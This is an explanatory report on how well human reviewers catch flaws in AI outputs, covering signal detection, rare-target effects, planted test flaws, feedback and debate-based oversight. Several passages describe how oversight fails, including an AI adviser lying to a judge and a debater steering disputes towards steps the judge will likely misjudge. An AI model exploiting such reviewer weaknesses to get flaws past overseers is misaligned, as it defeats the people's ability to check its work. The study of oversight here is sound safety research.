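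Recognising AI text and fixing hidden defects may depend on different knowledge. In Russell and colleagues' study, people who often used language models for writing were best at recognising AI text. Among Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers, success at fixing defects was related to self-rated skill in Python but not to experience with AI agents. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these percentages are rough.

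Discrimination experiments can also make people look worse than they would be as overseers. Many participants are untrained and in a hurry, and some of the machines have persona prompts. Overseers may have more time and better tools. But having tools is not enough. The programmers could run the code on their own examples, reread the requirements and question the agent, and they still missed most of the defects.

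The best evidence would come from testing the same people on spotting machine authorship and on catching a machine's errors, then checking whether their scores on the two correlate. No published study appears to report this correlation.

Loth and colleagues came close, because their participants judged both the source of news articles and whether the news was fake. People who said they were more familiar with fake news were more accurate about the source (a correlation of 0.35) and about authenticity (0.29). If this familiarity alone linked the two skills, the correlation between them would be only about 0.10 (0.35 × 0.29). However, about 98 per cent of the articles were machine-written, so accuracy about the source mostly reflects a readiness to answer "machine". The published counts are also inconsistent, because the paper gives a minimum of five articles per person but its totals work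 out at only about two each.

*Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 99 students each read one dialogue about exercise and mental health. The students rated accurate advice as more credible than pseudoscience (5.3 out of 7, against 3.7 and 3.4 for two pseudoscientific versions). Their guesses about whether an AI was involved were unrelated to their credibility ratings. The researchers conclude that people judge source and content independently. But because each student read only one dialogue, the study couldn't measure how well individual students tell good advice from bad, so it can't show whether those who do this well are also better at recognizing AI.

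Experiments on telling humans from AI are therefore useful for suggesting what might go wrong with human oversight, but they are a poor guide to how often reviewers will make mistakes. Error rates should come from testing reviewers on the kind of flaws they will have to find.

### Flaws missed and reviews needed

The calculation itself is simple. If b is the base rate, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

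share of flags that are right = b × h / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose that 1 output in 100 is flawed, and that a weak reviewer flags 57 per cent of flawed outputs and 52 per cent of sound ones, while a strong reviewer flags 93 per cent and 4 per cent. These are the rounded rates at which Russell and colleagues' two groups flagged AI and human articles. Nobody has shown that they apply to finding flaws. The table shows what would happen with 10,000 outputs.

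| | Weak reviewer | Strong reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs flagged | 57 | 93 |
| Flawed outputs missed | 43 | 7 |
| Sound outputs flagged | 5,148 | 396 |
| Flagged outputs that need a second review | 5,205 | 489 |
| Share of flags that are right | 1.1% | 19% |
| Share of approved outputs that are flawed | 0.9% | 0.07% |

The weak reviewer's flags are almost worthless. Of all outputs, 1 per cent are flawed, compared with 1.1 per cent of those this reviewer flags. Picking 5,205 outputs at random for a second review would find about 52 of the flawed ones, only five fewer than the reviewer's flags would, and the organisation would not have to pay for 10,000 first readings.

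The strong reviewer is very useful, but four out of five flags are still wrong, because there are 99 sound outputs for every flawed one. People who follow up these flags may start to dismiss them if they don't expect this. For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 4 per cent to about 0.9 per cent.

The base rate matters just as much. If 1 output in 10 were flawed, 72 per cent of the strong reviewer's flags would be right, but only 2.3 per cent would be right if 1 in 1,000 were flawed. A reviewer who did well in a trial where half the outputs were flawed can therefore seem much worse in ordinary work without having changed.

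Scoring reviewers by accuracy would again reward the wrong behaviour, because someone who approved everything unread would judge about 99 per cent of outputs correctly, compared with about 96 per cent for the strong reviewer.

### How rare targets change human attention

Research on visual search suggests that reviewers may miss a larger share of flaws when flaws are rare, which the table does not take into account. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people looked for a target in a series of images. People missed 7 per cent of targets when 50 per cent of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

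Targets are at least as rare in some real searches. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, about three or four in every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America have it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30 per cent for radiologists and 95 per cent for baggage screeners.

*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects, decide sooner that nothing is there, and give fewer false alarms and fewer hits.

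*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion shifted towards "absent" by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity (d′) didn't reliably change. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so publication bias may have exaggerated the average.

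The strong reviewer in the table misses 7 per cent of flaws, the same rate as the people in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment when targets were common. Suppose this reviewer's misses also rose to 30 per cent, with no change in d′. The false-alarm rate would fall to about 0.3 per cent. The reviewer would then flag only 104 of the 10,000 outputs, and two thirds of those flags would be right. Accuracy would rise from 96 to over 99 per cent. A manager who watched those figures would think the reviewer had improved, although 30 flaws now got through instead of 7.

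This shift isn't necessarily a sign of laziness. In signal detection theory, the criterion that keeps the total cost of errors lowest is

c = ln[((1 − b) / b) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)] / d′

If both errors were equally harmful, the strong reviewer should flag even less often and miss more than 40 per cent of the flaws. Missing 30 per cent would be best if a missed flaw did about three times as much harm as a false alarm. If a missed flaw in a medical summary or security software does far more harm than that, reviewers need to know, because from experience alone they will learn that flagging is usually a mistake.

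Reviewing an AI system's work may sometimes be more like sorting items into a vague category than searching an image. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments on this kind of sorting. When clear examples became rarer and people weren't told whether they were right, they widened the category to include borderline cases. When problems are rare, a reviewer looking for a definite bug might therefore miss more of them, while one deciding which answers are "misleading" might begin to flag trivial cases. Both predictions are inferences from simple visual tasks.

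The programmers' vigilance may have faded quickly. Those who met a hidden defect right after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed its checks caught 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they caught 1 of 11. But the second group had only six people, and seeing a visible failure made no difference to the overall rate of catching hidden defects.

### Adding items with known answers

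An organisation that plants known flaws in its reviewers' normal work to give them feedback can also use those flaws to measure their hit rate, the share of flaws they catch. Without planted flaws, an expert would have to check about 10,000 outputs to find 100 real flaws if 1 per cent of outputs were flawed. With 100 planted flaws, the organisation could estimate a reviewer's hit rate after one round of reviews. If the reviewer caught 93 of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 86 to 97 per cent. The false-alarm rate is easier to measure, because experts can check the outputs that reviewers flag.

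The planted items should be mixed into the daily work and look like the rest of it. Reviewers taking a separate exam in which half the items are flawed would expect flaws, so the exam would probably overstate how many they catch on an ordinary day.

Airport security already does this with Threat Image Projection, a system that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags. Many countries require it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that screeners who detect such a picture learn immediately that it was a test, and that those whose monthly results fall below a standard must have more training.

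Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10 per cent of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays with feedback, either spread throughout the task or together in the middle, raised the share of real targets they found. False alarms stayed below about 2 per cent. In a later experiment, planted targets raised the hit rate from 68 to 76 per cent.

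However, when people searched for both Ts and Os but all the planted targets were the same letter, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in the planted displays. By analogy, planting invented citations might make reviewers better at checking citations without helping them notice a misused statistic. Organisations should therefore plant many kinds of flaws, including kinds that reviewers haven't caught before.

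Other results are less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, adding test images didn't improve sensitivity more than having two people screen each image. There is good evidence that planted items can measure reviewers' performance, some evidence that they help people find rare visual targets, and no direct evidence here that they help people find flaws in an AI system's work.

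### Which feedback to give

Feedback helped Czech readers recognise AI text in a study by Milička and colleagues, but every pair of texts contained one human and one AI text, so the feedback couldn't lead readers to expect AI text to be rare. When targets are rare, most feedback confirms that there was no target. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every item made participants shift further towards answering "absent".

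A reviewer who hears "correct" after each of 99 approvals may learn mainly to approve. Immediate feedback on planted flaws, with occasional summaries of everything else, is probably better. The evidence on summaries is thin, since all six comparisons that Caruso and colleagues found came from one publication. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets work by making targets seem more common, not through feedback alone.

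Dissanayake and colleagues' study is closer to real oversight. Halfway through, the programmers saw how many defects they had missed in their first three solutions. They fixed 28 per cent of the hidden defects before this and 51 per cent afterwards, but their confidence hardly changed. Every programmer saw the results, so practice could also explain the improvement.

### Selecting reviewers by tested skill

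The table shows how much a scheme can gain by replacing a weak reviewer with a strong one. Evidence that people differ reliably in skill comes from Russell and colleagues' readers and from visual search research, where individual differences predict how well people find rare targets. Extending this to reviewing AI outputs is an inference, though the differences between beginner and advanced programmers support it.

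General reasoning tests are a weak substitute for testing people on the task they will do. Recchia and colleagues gave such tests to the people who questioned a language model. Accuracy on the main task correlated only weakly with numeracy (0.25) and logical reasoning (0.15), and not significantly with a test of whether people resist tempting wrong answers.

Organisations should select overseers on both how many planted flaws they miss and how often they raise false alarms, because anyone can score perfectly on the first by flagging everything and on the second by flagging nothing. They should also retest the people they choose on new items, because the top scorer among many candidates has usually been somewhat lucky.

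### Questioning the system and checking its work

The evidence for live questioning is mixed. It helped some participants in Recchia and colleagues' study expose contradictions, but the participants as a group did worse than the model alone, even though the researchers had advised them on how to cross-examine it.

Questioning can make a judge easier to mislead. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues compared an AI judge that read one argument from an AI adviser with one that could also question the adviser. Telling the truth gave the adviser less of an advantage over lying when the judge could ask questions. The test was small, and people might do better than an AI judge. It is reasonable to have reviewers ask for evidence they can check elsewhere, but there is little reason to think a longer conversation helps by itself.

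Checks that don't depend on anyone's impression are more promising, as long as people remember what the checks cover. The programmers readily noticed defects when the automatic checks failed. But many accepted code with a hidden defect when it passed the checks, although the instructions had warned that passing didn't guarantee correct code.

A clearer display does not replace such a check. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* that people missed small but important errors when they read a detailed record of an AI agent's steps. They then built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

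Automatic checks also make the remaining flaws rarer. Suppose a program removes half of the 100 flawed outputs in the example before the strong reviewer sees them. Only 3 or 4 flaws will get past both, instead of 7, but the share of the reviewer's flags that are right will fall from 19 to about 11 per cent. The reviewer may also become less watchful, and their hit rate may fall because the program has removed the easiest flaws. Anyone who adds a check should therefore measure the reviewer again.

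### Deciding what to send to an expert

If an expert sees only the outputs that a reviewer flags, the expert cannot catch the flaws that the reviewer missed. Suppose a second reviewer, as accurate as the strong one and making independent errors, rereads the 489 flagged outputs and can overrule the first. False alarms would fall from 396 to about 16, but missed flaws would rise from 7 to about 14. If the second reviewer instead read the 9,511 approved outputs, they would catch nearly all of the missed flaws, but this would require 9,511 more readings and add about 380 false alarms. Real reviewers make some of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

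A simulation of food-assistance payments in the United States supports checking some outputs that nobody has flagged. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), an AI system flags cases that may contain errors and people review them. If the system flags 60 per cent of the errors it can detect, 17 jurisdictions reach their target when people review only flagged cases, and 25 do when people also carry out ordinary reviews of other cases. Even if the system flags every error it can detect, the numbers are 21 and 27, because there are some types of error it cannot detect. These results depend on assumed rates, but in any scheme where people see only what one filter selects, they will not see the errors it misses.

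A judge's confidence is a poor way to decide which cases to send to an expert. If the programmers had asked for help whenever their confidence was 3 or lower, an expert would have seen only 9 of the 43 hidden defects the programmers missed.

Signs of effort may work better. The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time probably went on fixing the code. The 16 people who caught one hidden defect and missed another rated their own checking almost a point higher, out of 5, on the task with the defect they caught. These results suggest sending an expert the outputs that a reviewer approved unusually quickly or reported checking less thoroughly than usual. Nobody has tested this rule, and reviewers could easily defeat it by waiting before they click "approve".

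### Judging one small step at a time

Scalable oversight methods often break a hard question into smaller ones. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that current methods assume a single person can judge each part clearly and correctly. The researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute, and one of them, Geoffrey Irving, helped propose debate.

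They are concerned about a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research meant to show that the next AI system is safe. They argue that this could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. For example, researchers might train a model to misbehave and run an experiment on it, and someone may then have to decide how much the result shows about a new model. Experts may disagree about this even after breaking the larger question into parts.

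Small error rates compound when a conclusion needs every step to be right. If a person judges each of 20 steps correctly 95 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, all 20 judgements will be correct only 36 per cent of the time. Debate can reduce this problem by having the judge decide only one disputed step. But a debater defending a wrong answer has reason to steer the dispute towards a step that the judge is likely to get wrong.

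Combining the parts is also difficult, because their errors may be connected. Suppose ten papers all suggest that a system is safe, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on the same assumption, which has a 5 per cent chance of being false, the chance that they are all wrong is at least 5 per cent. Bowkis and colleagues expect such hidden connections to be common, because the AI agents share training data and the human reviewers share biases.

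They also expect the remaining errors to be hard for people to find. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as putting a secret test of a model in a file whose name reveals the test's purpose. If this is right, reviewers will catch a larger share of planted flaws than of real ones, especially if people wrote the planted flaws.

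One objection is that science has progressed despite many bad individual judgements, because later work exposes earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues accept this but reply that a wrong safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. Their reply is strongest for systems whose first serious failure would be catastrophic. It is weaker for an ordinary coding assistant, because users will report many of the errors that reviewers miss and the developer can fix them.

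Bowkis and colleagues still think that breaking a task down is useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole. Whether this is true of safety research is an open question, and they suggest ways to test it. Researchers could compare oversight methods by giving non-experts questions that they find hard but experts can answer. They could also have one team hide errors in research papers and another team try to find them with AI help. Such tests would provide hit rates for these harder judgements, and false-alarm rates too if some of the papers were sound.
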